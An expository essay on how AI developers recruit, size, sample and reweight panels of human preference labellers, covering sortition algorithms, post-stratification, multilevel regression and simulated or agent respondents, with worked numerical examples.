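Users can judge responses to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what a stranger meant. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, see this as a cheap source of labels from people who often know more about the subject than a hired labeller would. The labels leave out people who don't use the product and users who ignore the comparison, and heavy users probably have more chances to answer.

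Quality is the main difficulty. Users have no reason to answer carefully, and a company can't slip in test questions as it can with paid staff. Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one known to be better, and watching how often each user picks the better model:

P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the better model, and η measures attention from 0, for someone clicking at random, to 1, for someone paying full attention. If μ is 0.7, fully attentive users pick the better model 70% of the time and random clickers 50%. The company estimates η for each user and trains only on labels from users with high estimates.

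This works only if attentive users have similar tastes. Someone who reads both responses carefully may like the supposedly weaker model just as much, perhaps because it is less chatty. They pick each model half the time, so the method treats them as a random clicker and discards their labels. Cai and Li acknowledge that the data alone cannot separate attention from taste. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 looks the same as a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2, since both pick the better model 60% of the time.

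For most of their analysis, they assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. Where that assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ by labelling a few dozen examples. That would bring back a form of OpenAI's screening, because users' labels would count only if they fit a standard set by people the company selected.

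### Keeping track of who gave each label

Little is public about who labels for the leading models now. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Chalkidis which found that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds or training. Cai and Li state that the large companies employ teams of full-time labellers, but not where those people live or how the companies choose them. Research datasets give a clearer picture, though they may not resemble the panels behind commercial products. *Cultivating Pluralism* compares three of them:

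| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per labeller | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labellers per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Separate labels for each person | no | yes | yes |

The figure of 115 for Anthropic may be too low, because Bai and colleagues list 28 regular workers separately from the 115 workers from the wider pool.

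Researchers can do more to correct for a skewed panel later if the dataset links labels to the people who gave them. Suppose 80 labellers under 35 and 20 older ones compare two responses, and 70% of the younger group and 30% of the older group choose A. A gets 62 of the 100 votes. If the two age groups are equally large in the target population, A's true support is 50%, and a researcher who knows each labeller's age can correct the result by weighting. The total alone is not enough to make this correction, because it would also be 62 if about 62% of each group had chosen A.

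Giving each labeller an anonymous number is useful even if their age and nationality aren't recorded. Researchers can then see whether a few people supplied most of the labels, and can set some people's labels aside to test whether a model predicts them. To correct for a group's share of the population, they also need to know which labellers belong to it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran demographic surveys in 2022, but the surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the labels.

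Averaging loses information in a similar way. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, although the second panel is divided. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the mean of five people's scores, and its makers later released the individual ones. The individual scores matter because much of the disagreement is real. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref, and that simple error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

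Recording labellers' demographics cannot correct for groups that never took part. None of the regular Anthropic workers surveyed was over 54, so weighting their labels could not show what older Americans prefer. Detailed records also put labellers' privacy at risk, particularly in small teams. Seven of the nationalities in OpenAI's survey seem to have had one respondent each, and a colleague could probably identify the only Uruguayan on a team of 40. Recording broader categories, such as region instead of nationality, reduces that risk but limits which imbalances anyone can correct later.

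## How many people to ask and how to draw them

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 labels on whether people prefer cautious responses or blunt ones. It could collect 50 labels from each of 20 people, or one from each of 1,000 people. It would learn far more about the population by asking 1,000 people.

### A thousand labels from twenty people

A panel's average can miss the population's average for two reasons: people differ from one another, and the same person's labels vary from one comparison to the next. If the developer draws m people at random and collects n labels from each, the variance of the panel's average is:

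variance = (between-person variance + within-person variance / n) / m

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Collecting more labels per person reduces only the within-person part of the variance, while asking more people also reduces the between-person part.

Suppose the between-person variance is 0.02 and the within-person variance is 0.08, which would fit a population that picks the cautious response about 89% of the time. With 20 people and 50 labels each, the standard error is √((0.02 + 0.0016)/20), or about 0.033. With 1,000 people and one label each, it is √(0.10/1,000), or 0.010. More labels from the same 20 people could reduce their standard error only to about 0.032. Their 1,000 labels give about the same precision as single labels from 93 people.

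The size of the gap depends on why people disagree. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people chose response A. If each person has a 73% chance of choosing A every time they are asked, 20 people with 50 labels each do as well as 1,000 people with one label each, with a standard error of 0.014. If each person always makes the same choice, repeated labels add nothing, and the standard error for the 20 people is 0.099. The standard error for the 1,000 people is 0.014 in both cases, so asking them is safer for a developer that doesn't know how firm people's preferences are.

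Unequal workloads make a panel effectively smaller. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half the data. If those five contributed equally and the other 51 split the rest evenly, differences between people would cause as much error as on a panel of 18 with equal workloads.

Collecting only one label from each person can still waste money, because finding and training people costs something too. If recruiting a person costs r times as much as a label, the most precise panel for a fixed budget has about this many labels per person:

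n = √(r × within-person variance / between-person variance)

If recruiting a person costs $9 and each label costs $1, the variances above give n = √(9 × 4) = 6. A budget of $3,000 then pays for six labels from each of 200 people, with a standard error of 0.013. The same budget would pay for one label from each of 300 people, with a standard error of 0.018. With only one label per person, the developer also can't tell whether people firmly disagree or are wavering, or learn what any one person likes.

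### What extra labels cannot fix in a preference model

A similar limit applies to a trained preference model. Barreto and colleagues compare a model's loss on the panel's labels with its loss over the whole population, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a label on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Proposition 1 covers any single model. With probability at least 1 − δ:

|population loss − panel loss| ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

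W is how much the loss varies between one person's labels, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more labels per person (raising n) shrinks W/n towards zero but leaves B unchanged, so the bound never reaches zero if the number of people is fixed. Adding people (raising m) does bring the bound towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each person gives only one label.

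With W = 0.08, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.170 for 20 people with 50 labels each, 0.167 for 20 people with unlimited labels, and 0.028 for 1,000 people with one label each. For any fixed total of labels, the bound is lowest when a person is drawn anew for each label, though Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible.

The variance formula gives a better reason to expect lasting error than the upper bound does, because the between-person part of the variance remains until more people join. An upper bound that stays above zero doesn't prove that the error does, and this one stays slightly above zero even when B is zero and people don't differ at all.

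The proposition also assumes that the labellers are drawn at random from the people the model is for. OpenAI and Anthropic did not recruit that way in 2022. If contractors are used in place of users, the bound covers the error about people like the contractors but not the difference between contractors and users. The other, milder assumptions are that each labeller judges the same number of comparisons and that these are a random sample of the ones that person would encounter.

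Proposition 1 also applies only to a model the developer chose without looking at the labels. In practice, developers choose the model that best fits the panel's labels, so its loss on those labels understates its true loss. Barreto and colleagues account for this in a second proposition, where the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced.

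Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, makes the cost of that flexibility explicit. He treats a preference dataset as a random sample of pairs, each consisting of a person and a question with two possible answers. To keep the gap between sample and population below ε for every model that training could produce, it is enough to have:

labels ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. It is the size of the largest group of questions for which the set contains a model to match each possible pattern of answers. Doubling V requires a little over twice as many labels, and halving ε requires a little over four times as many. The constant c is unspecified, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many labels to collect. The formula also assumes a new draw of a person for each label,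 so 1,000 labels from 20 people can't be counted as 1,000.

### Larger panels from a skewed pool

If the recruitment pool is skewed, enlarging the panel brings its average closer to the pool's average, not the target population's. Suppose half the target population lives in cities, and 90% of city dwellers but only 50% of other people prefer the cautious response. Overall, 70% of the population prefers it. If 80% of a labelling company's workers live in cities, the share in a random sample of those workers will approach 82% as the sample grows.

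With 100 workers, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points. With 10,000 it is about 0.4, so the developer could report 82% with a margin of error of less than one point and still be wrong by 12 points. A random sample of 15 people from the whole population would typically be about as accurate. Weighting can correct the error if the developer knows where its labellers live and knows that location is what matters.

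### Drawing a panel by lottery

To avoid a skewed pool, a developer could invite people at random from the whole target population. Organisers of citizens' assemblies do this through sortition, and some of the panels they select have had real influence. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. A typical selection has four steps:

1. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or households.
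2. Those willing to serve volunteer, and report characteristics such as their age and education.
3. Organisers set quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.
4. A program draws a panel from the volunteers by lottery, subject to all the quotas at once.

Bias enters when people decide whether to volunteer. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically 2–5% of those invited are willing to take part. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 random households, which held about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 people volunteered for the 110 seats.

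Only four of the 1,715 volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change. In proportion to the population, this group should have had 6.5 seats, so even seating all four would have left it underrepresented. A proportional share of the volunteers would have been about 100, so unconcerned people volunteered at about one twenty-fifth of the average rate, which random invitations could not prevent. Inviting many more people would probably have filled the seats, but the few unconcerned people who volunteer for a climate assembly may not be typical of the rest.

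Flanigan and colleagues propose correcting for differences in willingness to take part. If person i volunteers with probability qᵢ when invited, their chance of a seat once they have volunteered should be proportional to 1/qᵢ. A volunteer from a group where 2% of those invited say yes is then five times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer from a group where 10% do. Before the invitations go out, members of both groups therefore have about the same chance of a seat.

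Organisers can't observe qᵢ directly because they learn nothing about the people who never reply. The researchers estimated it by comparing the volunteers' characteristics with those of 1,915 people in the European Social Survey. Educated, older and urban people seemed more willing to take part. In a simulated population of 60 million, the correction gave everyone a nearly equal chance of selection, whereas the method then in use gave some people less than half an equal chance and others about 1.3 times an equal chance. But the researchers assumed in the simulation that their estimates of qᵢ were correct, so it doesn't test them. The correction also treats people with the same recorded characteristics as equally willing, so it can't remove bias caused by an unrecorded opinion that affects willingness.

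### Making the lottery as equal as the quotas allow

Quotas usually force organisers to give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates. An equal lottery would give everyone a 10% chance, but the quotas give graduates 6.25% on average and non-graduates 25%. If half the population are graduates, these unequal chances exactly offset graduates volunteering four times as often.

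Quotas on six or eight characteristics at once make it hard to find any valid panel, and harder still to run a fair lottery. Older programs added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that one widely used program of this kind almost never picked certain volunteers. These volunteers tended to have many characteristics that were common in the pool, which made them easy to replace.

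Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest selection probability as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest as far as possible, and so on. To do this, the program works out a whole lottery before drawing anything:

- It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over them.
- It searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer and adds it to the list.
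- It repeats this until no further panel would help, then draws one panel from the finished lottery.

The program never has to list every valid panel, because some small set of panels is always enough for the fairest lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on data from ten assemblies. In one, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance of selection would have been 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%. In the median assembly, the older program gave 46% of volunteers a chance below LEXIMIN's lowest.

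Organisers can also let volunteers check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers listed 1,000 panels and chose one by drawing a three-digit number from lottery machines in a live broadcast. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the panels included them. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) studied this kind of draw, in which every listed panel is equally likely, as a way to make selection by lottery more transparent.

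LEXIMIN equalises the chances of selection among volunteers, not across the whole population. Suppose that trusting and distrustful people each make up half the population, trusting people volunteer twice as often, and no quota covers trust. Equal chances within the pool would then give trusting people about two-thirds of the seats. A developer that used LEXIMIN to choose labellers from a company's registered workers would face the same problem, and would have to decide which characteristics to set quotas for.

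### When a panel decides for everyone

For panels with authority to decide, the main concern is how far their decision would be from the one the whole population would make. Computer scientists study this by representing people as points in an abstract space, with more similar people closer together. Most of their results assume that organisers draw panel members directly from the whole population and that nobody refuses to take part.

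In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (2022), Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues measure how well a panel represents someone by the distance to that person's q-th closest panel member. If q is 1, one similar person on the panel is enough, which might suit a panel looking for harms. If q is more than half the panel, a majority must be close to that person, which makes more sense when the panel votes. A selection method's score is the worst-case ratio of the total distance under the best possible panel to the expected total under the method. It runs from 0 to 1.

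Uniform selection makes every possible panel of m people equally likely. When q is more than half of m, it scores at least ½ × (m − q + 1)/m. For a panel of 100 with q = 60, that is about 0.2, so the expected distance is at most about five times the best possible. Ebadian and colleagues prove that when q is half of m or less, no lottery with nearly equal chances can guarantee a score above zero.

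A small case shows how uniform selection can score zero. Suppose a large population is split into two equal camps, people are identical within each camp, m = 10 and q = 5. A panel with five people from each camp gives everyone a distance of zero. A random draw produces a five–five split only about a quarter of the time, and any other split leaves some people at a positive distance, which is infinitely worse than zero. In practice, however, uniform selection scored well on average on two demographic datasets, even for small q.

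*Can a Few Decide for Many?* goes from who is on the panel to what the panel chooses. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) place the options in the same space as the people, so that a person's distance from an option is how much they dislike it. They assume that the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. Metric distortion then compares that choice with the best option for everyone:

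distortion = expected total distance from the population to the panel's choice / total distance from the population to the best option

Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all arrangements of people and options. A value of 1 would mean the panel's choice was always as good as the population's. In one of the paper's examples, there are ten people and three options, whose total distances are 101, 39 and 49. A random panel of two picks these options with probabilities 17/45, 2/5 and 2/9 (ties go to the worst option). The expected total distance is about 64.6, so the ratio for this arrangement is 64.6/39, or about 1.66.

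If organisers draw a panel of m people from a population of N and give everyone the same chance of a seat, the distortion is at most 3 − 2m/N, however many options there are. For a small panel, that limit is close to 3. If they choose a small panel by a fixed rule instead of a lottery, they cannot guarantee a distortion much below 5. Equal chances alone aren't enough to bring the distortion close to 1. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two fixed halves of the population is seated, everyone has the same chance, but the distortion can be almost 2.

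Uniform selection does better when the number of options is limited. With a options and any ε up to 1, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the distortion is at most 1 + ε if the panel has about this many members:

m = (25/(2ε²)) × ln(144a/ε)

For ten options, the formula gives about 400 people at ε = 0.5 and about 12,000 at ε = 0.1. With the smaller ε, raising the number of options to 1,000 increases the panel only to about 17,700. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a panel for the whole world need be no larger than one for Iceland.

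These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. When Caragiannis and colleagues simulated panels using American and Austrian survey data, average distortion approached 1 with panels of no more than 40. They built the distances from characteristics such as sex and education and used the respondents themselves as the options, so the simulations are only weak evidence about real disagreements. They also prove that the required size must grow roughly in line with ln(a)/ε², so the form of the formula is close to the best possible.

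A selection method with a good expected result can still produce a disastrous panel. Uniform selection might, with a tiny probability, fill all 100 seats from a group of 100 eccentrics in a population of a million, and their choice could be about 10,000 times worse than the best one. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) presents an algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, that rules this out. It widens a circle around every person at the same rate until one circle contains N/m people, where N is the population and m is the number of seats. It then seats one of them at random, sets the others aside and repeats the process with the rest of the population.

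Everyone still has an equal chance of a seat, but any large cluster of similar people is sure to have members on the panel. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with three or more seats, even the worst panel this algorithm could draw has a distortion of at most 127. That bound is weak, but it doesn't grow with the population. The algorithm also requires data on where everyone in the population stands, which a developer rarely has.

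Real panels may not find the option that is best for their members, and they may have endless options. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, address both problems, again for uniform draws. Their panel sizes hold up to constants that the results leave unspecified:

- *Dividing a budget among p projects.* Each person's dissatisfaction must change smoothly with the allocation. If the panel comes close to the best allocation for its members, a panel of order (p/ε²) × log(1/ε) adds at most ε to the expected error for the population.
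- *Choosing a point in a space with t dimensions.* The panel must pick the point with the least total distance to its members. A panel of order (t/ε²) × log(1/ε) keeps the distortion within 1 + ε, even with infinitely many points to choose from.
- *Avoiding an extreme choice.* Under the same assumption about how the panel picks, a panel of order log(1/δ) is enough to keep its choice, with probability 1 − δ, within a little more than twice the average person's distance from the best point.

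The result for a space with t dimensions is the most relevant to language models, because they can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. It suggests that panel size should depend on how many independent ways people's preferences differ, not on how many responses are possible. If people disagree only about length and caution, t is 2. If they also disagree about religion, humour and formality, t is 5, and the panel should be about two and a half times as large.

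Brustle and colleagues also call a panel ε-representative if the distribution of some characteristic on the panel is within ε of the population's, in the same Wasserstein distance used for the similarity score. A panel needs on the order of (log ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε² people to achieve this for ℓ numerical characteristics at once. Matching the population on 100 characteristics instead of ten therefore takes only a modestly larger panel.

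These guarantees don't carry over directly to a panel of labellers. Brustle and colleagues leave open how quotas would change the sizes, and a uniform draw from the population isn't possible when only 2–5% of people accept an invitation. Labellers also judge pairs of responses individually instead of meeting to choose an option that suits them all, and the developer's training method turns their labels into a decision. Even a perfectly drawn panel could therefore end up with a model that few of its members would have chosen.

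## Correcting a skewed panel with weights and simulated respondents

Developers often have to work with labels they have already collected. If the panel has too many people of one kind, developers can give those people's labels less weight and other people's more. Survey researchers do the same with opinion polls, and their simplest method is post-stratification.

### Weighting groups to match the population

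Take the earlier panel of 80 younger and 20 older labellers. Call the younger people group A and the older people group B, and suppose again that each group makes up half of the target population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel:

weight in A = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625

weight in B = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5

As before, 70% of A and 30% of B approve of a response, for a total of 62 people. After weighting, the 56 approvals from A count as 35 and the 6 from B count as 15. Approval falls from 62% to 50%, which is the approval rate in the whole population if the panel members are typical of their groups.

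The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on 20 people. The effective sample size measures the cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example this is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the weighted panel is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 64 people. Recruiting more people from A would barely help. With 10,000 people from A and the same 20 from B, the effective sample size would be only about 80. A panel of 100 with five people from B would have an effective sample size of 19.

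### Putting the weights into training

As *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets it out, the loss on a single label is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and training normally minimises its plain average over all labels. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, minimise a weighted average over people instead:

weighted loss = sum of [wᵢ × average loss on person i's labels] / sum of wᵢ

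Here wᵢ is person i's weight. Because the formula averages each person's labels first, someone who gave 500 labels counts no more than someone with the same weight who gave 20. This averaging alone would have stopped Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers from dominating its 2022 data, and it requires only an anonymous ID number for each labeller. The weights then correct for group size. In the example, where labellers chose between two responses, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is 0.49 without weights and 0 with them.

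Developers can also copy labels. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times. Multiplying by 1.6 turns weights of 0.625 and 2.5 into 1 and 4, so every label from B appears four times. This works with any training software, although rounding can distort the correction. The copies contain no new information, so the effective sample size is still 64.

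Eckman and colleagues tested the method on programs that classify tweets as offensive or not. They started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real labels, and simulated a population split equally between lenient and strict people. The lenient people were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real labellers to call a tweet offensive, and the strict people were more likely by the same amount. A balanced dataset had six simulated labels of each type per tweet. Two skewed datasets had three strict labels per tweet and either six or nine lenient ones. In a corrected dataset, the researchers copied the three strict labels to make six.

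They then measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's predicted probability matches the share of people who called the tweet offensive. Classifiers trained on the skewed data were less well calibrated, and the problem grew as the two types of people disagreed more. With the copied labels, calibration was about as good as with balanced data. The classifiers' yes-or-no verdicts were about equally accurate with every dataset, because a change in probability from 80% to 70% doesn't change the verdict. A developer that checks only how often a preference model picks the same response as the labellers could miss a skewed panel for the same reason.

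The results for hate speech were less clear. Only about 17% of those labels were positive, and copying brought no improvement over the full set of tweets, though there were signs of improvement on tweets that people disagreed about. The simulation also tested the method under the most favourable conditions, because Eckman and colleagues weighted on the only trait that made their labellers differ.

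Sana and colleagues used real preference labels from 1,394 PRISM participants. They ran LEXIMIN, the lottery algorithm for citizens' assemblies, to select panels of 145 that matched American adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They weighted each person by their chance of selection, which works much like post-stratification. In the earlier example, a lottery that seats 20 people from each group picks each member of A with probability 0.25 and each member of B with probability 1, the same one-to-four ratio as the weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

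The researchers trained one copy of a Llama model on all the labels without weights, another on all the labels with weights, and a third on the labels of one panel of 145. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles drawn from an earlier consultation of about 1,000 Americans. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the model trained on the small panel beat it 62% of the time.

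Better representation can't easily explain the second result. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw, so both methods target the same population. They drew only one panel, which may have done well by chance. The panel's model was also trained on each label about ten times as often, although it still did better when the researchers shortened the training. Only 56 of the 145 people were in the American part of PRISM, so people from Britain and elsewhere stood in for Americans with similar traits.

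### Groups with few people on the panel

Weighting gets harder as the number of traits grows. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) simulates a survey that divides people by 51 states, 12 age bands and four income bands, which makes 2,448 combinations. Even a panel of 3,000 would leave many of these empty, and weighting can't represent a combination that has no panellists. A common workaround called raking adjusts the weights to match the population totals for each trait separately, but with many traits the weights can vary so much that the estimates become unstable.

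Multilevel regression with post-stratification replaces the raw average in each combination with a prediction. The first step fits a model of this form to everyone's answers at once:

P(approve) = sigmoid(baseline + state effect + age effect + income effect)

The second step combines the predictions according to how many people in the population belong to each combination:

population estimate = sum of (Nⱼ × θⱼ) / sum of Nⱼ

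Here θⱼ is the predicted approval in combination j, and Nⱼ is the number of people in it, a count usually taken from a census. The same formula estimates approval in a subgroup, such as people over 65, if the sums include only that subgroup's combinations.

The method improves estimates for small groups through partial pooling, which moves a group's estimate towards what the model would predict from everyone else, and moves it more when the group has few people on the panel. Suppose the model predicts 60% approval in a state, but all four labellers who live there approve. A simplified version of the calculation counts the prediction as a number of people equal to the variance of individual answers divided by the variance between states. If those variances are 0.24 and 0.02, the prediction counts as 12 people, and the estimate is (4 × 100% + 12 × 60%)/16 = 70%. If 36 labellers lived there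 and all approved, the estimate would be 90%.

When a state has no labellers, its estimate is just the prediction. Gao and colleagues improve these predictions for ordered traits such as age by pulling the estimate for each age band towards those of neighbouring bands instead of towards the overall average. In their simulations, this reduced the error when few older people responded. A developer with no labellers over 54 could use it to make a more sensible guess about older people, though the guess would still be based on younger ones.

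A 2012 poll of American voters shows how much the method can correct. Researchers asked Xbox users whom they supported for president and received over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women, according to Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, an account by one of the researchers. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* reports that the adjusted results were in line with those of leading forecasters, who combined hundreds of conventional polls. But everyone in that poll answered the same question. If a dataset has only one labeller per comparison, the method has little data on each one unless the developer first groups similar comparisons, for example all those between a cautious response and a blunt one.

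### When weighting makes the estimate worse

All these methods assume that panel members from a group resemble the group's other members on the question being asked. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) states this assumption formally by requiring that, among people with the same recorded traits, a person's answer be independent of whether they are in the sample.

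In the example, suppose the 20 people from B joined because they enjoy testing chatbots, and 30% of them approve of the response, compared with 50% of B as a whole. If the people from A are typical of their group, true approval in the population is 60%. The unweighted estimate of 62% was almost right, but weighting moves it to 50% because it gives more influence to 20 unusual people. The effective sample size is still 64, so it doesn't reveal the error.

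Weighting can also leave most of the error in real surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested three weighting methods, alone and in combination, on more than 30,000 interviews from three companies whose panels anyone could join, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks. Unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best method reduced that to 6, removing only about 30% of the error. Pew also describes two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often helped very little and sometimes increased the error.

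The choice of traits probably matters. When Pew compared nine such samples, the most accurate one used weights based on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as demographics, though its statistical method was also more elaborate. For a preference model, useful traits might include how often people use chatbots and how religious they are. The developer also needs the same information about the target population, and a census often won't have it.

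### Simulated respondents

When a panel includes nobody from a group, some researchers fill the gap with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a given person or group would. The obvious method is to give a model a demographic profile and ask it the question. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) instead build a varied set of simulated respondents and then weight them to match real data.

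The method starts with up to 300 written profiles for each survey, which describe traits such as a person's ideology or habits of decision-making. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answers the survey once with each profile. A program generates more of the kinds of profile that produce varied answers, and when nearly all the simulated respondents agree on a question, it writes new profiles meant to produce disagreement. A regression then selects a smaller set of respondents and weights them so that their combined answers match the real population's, rather than matching people's traits as post-stratification does.

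The researchers tested the method on 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative survey run by Pew. In each round they used the real answers to 85% of the questions and predicted the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, which means the predicted share of people choosing an option was typically off by about 12 percentage points. When they simply asked a model for diverse profiles, the error was 0.025, or about 16 points. Profiles based on American census data did worst, at 0.029, or about 17 points. All three sets of profiles had the same regression step, so the difference in error came from the profiles.

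The real answers were essential, however. In one round, replacing the fitted weights with a plain average doubled the typical error from about 9 points to 18. Wang, Khoo and Wang claim only that the method can predict answers to unasked questions within the same survey. A developer could use the method to extend what it knows about a group, but would first need a good survey of that group. The tests also did not involve comparing chatbot responses.

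The method was also less accurate for Hong Kong than for the United States or Britain, with a mean squared error of 0.024 compared with about 0.015. Profiles written for Americans but weighted to fit Hong Kong's answers did better on average than profiles written for Hong Kong, but the Hong Kong profiles more often did better on the questions where the two populations differed most. A developer most needs to hear from a group missing from its panel on those questions.

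### Flattened and misportrayed groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to expect simulated respondents to misrepresent the groups they stand in for. Online text seldom reveals its author's identity, so what a model learns about blind people, for instance, may well come from sighted writers. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which discourages the less common views within a group.

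They checked this with 3,200 people, 16 demographic identities and four language models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to, and the researchers compared the models' answers with both. When the question was what it is like to belong to a group in America, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

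The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 responses, the two GPT models typically covered only three of five possible positions. This lack of variety would be a serious problem in a weighted panel. If 30% of group B approve of a response but simulated members always give the majority's answer, approval in B falls to zero and the population estimate drops from 50% to 35%.

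Misportrayal did not appear in the tasks most like labelling, where people judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote text more positively. In those tasks, identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson therefore think simulated respondents may be acceptable for some labelling that would otherwise cost too much. But such labelling is where a developer worried about a skewed panel would need them least, because when groups give much the same answers, the skew has little effect and weighting hardly matters either.

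Some of the problems can be partly fixed. Prompting a model with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the words "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but it helped less for white identities. Making the models' word choice more random did not make their answers as varied as people's before the text became incoherent.

*Prompts to Proxies* instead doesn't treat any simulated respondent as a member of a group. Only the weighted total has to match, and developers can check it against real answers. The method's profiles produced more varied answers than the census-based ones, so it reduces flattening in the total. But it can't show what a particular minority thinks unless the developer has that minority's answers to fit it to.

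The 2023 models are old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same limitations. The poor results for census profiles in *Prompts to Proxies* fit that prediction, though they are indirect evidence.

### Agents that speak for real people

A simulated respondent is on firmer ground if it starts from an interview with the person it represents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans recruited on Prolific, using quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

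- In direct discussion, they debated the budget with four AI agents that played invented people.
- With a pluralistic agent, an AI agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion.
- In the baseline, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself, using four mock interviews as well.

Participants rated direct discussion highest, at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct discussion on a satisfaction questionnaire. They closed 82% on a fairness questionnaire, where the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

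The share recovered depends on the measure. The 68% matches the ratio of two effects on the satisfaction questionnaire, 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 58% for side-by-side ratings of the three processes and 40% for ratings during the discussions. Direct discussion also meant talking to AI agents, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with a meeting of people. When asked to imagine choosing between the two, participants split evenly.

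Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, which is encouraging, but satisfaction with a process doesn't show that its result reflects the public. People with positive attitudes to AI rated all three processes higher, and Anthis and colleagues note that their sample leaves out people who don't use online survey platforms. An agent also argues from views the participant gave beforehand. Participants changed their own budgets slightly less after an agent spoke for them (13.9 percentage points on average) than after direct discussion (15.4 points).

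In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly varied agents' instructions across 5,947 discussions, all between agents representing invented people. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each invented person wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly, and arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Influence varied by model too, with Claude Opus 5 agents having the most and Mistral Large agents the least.

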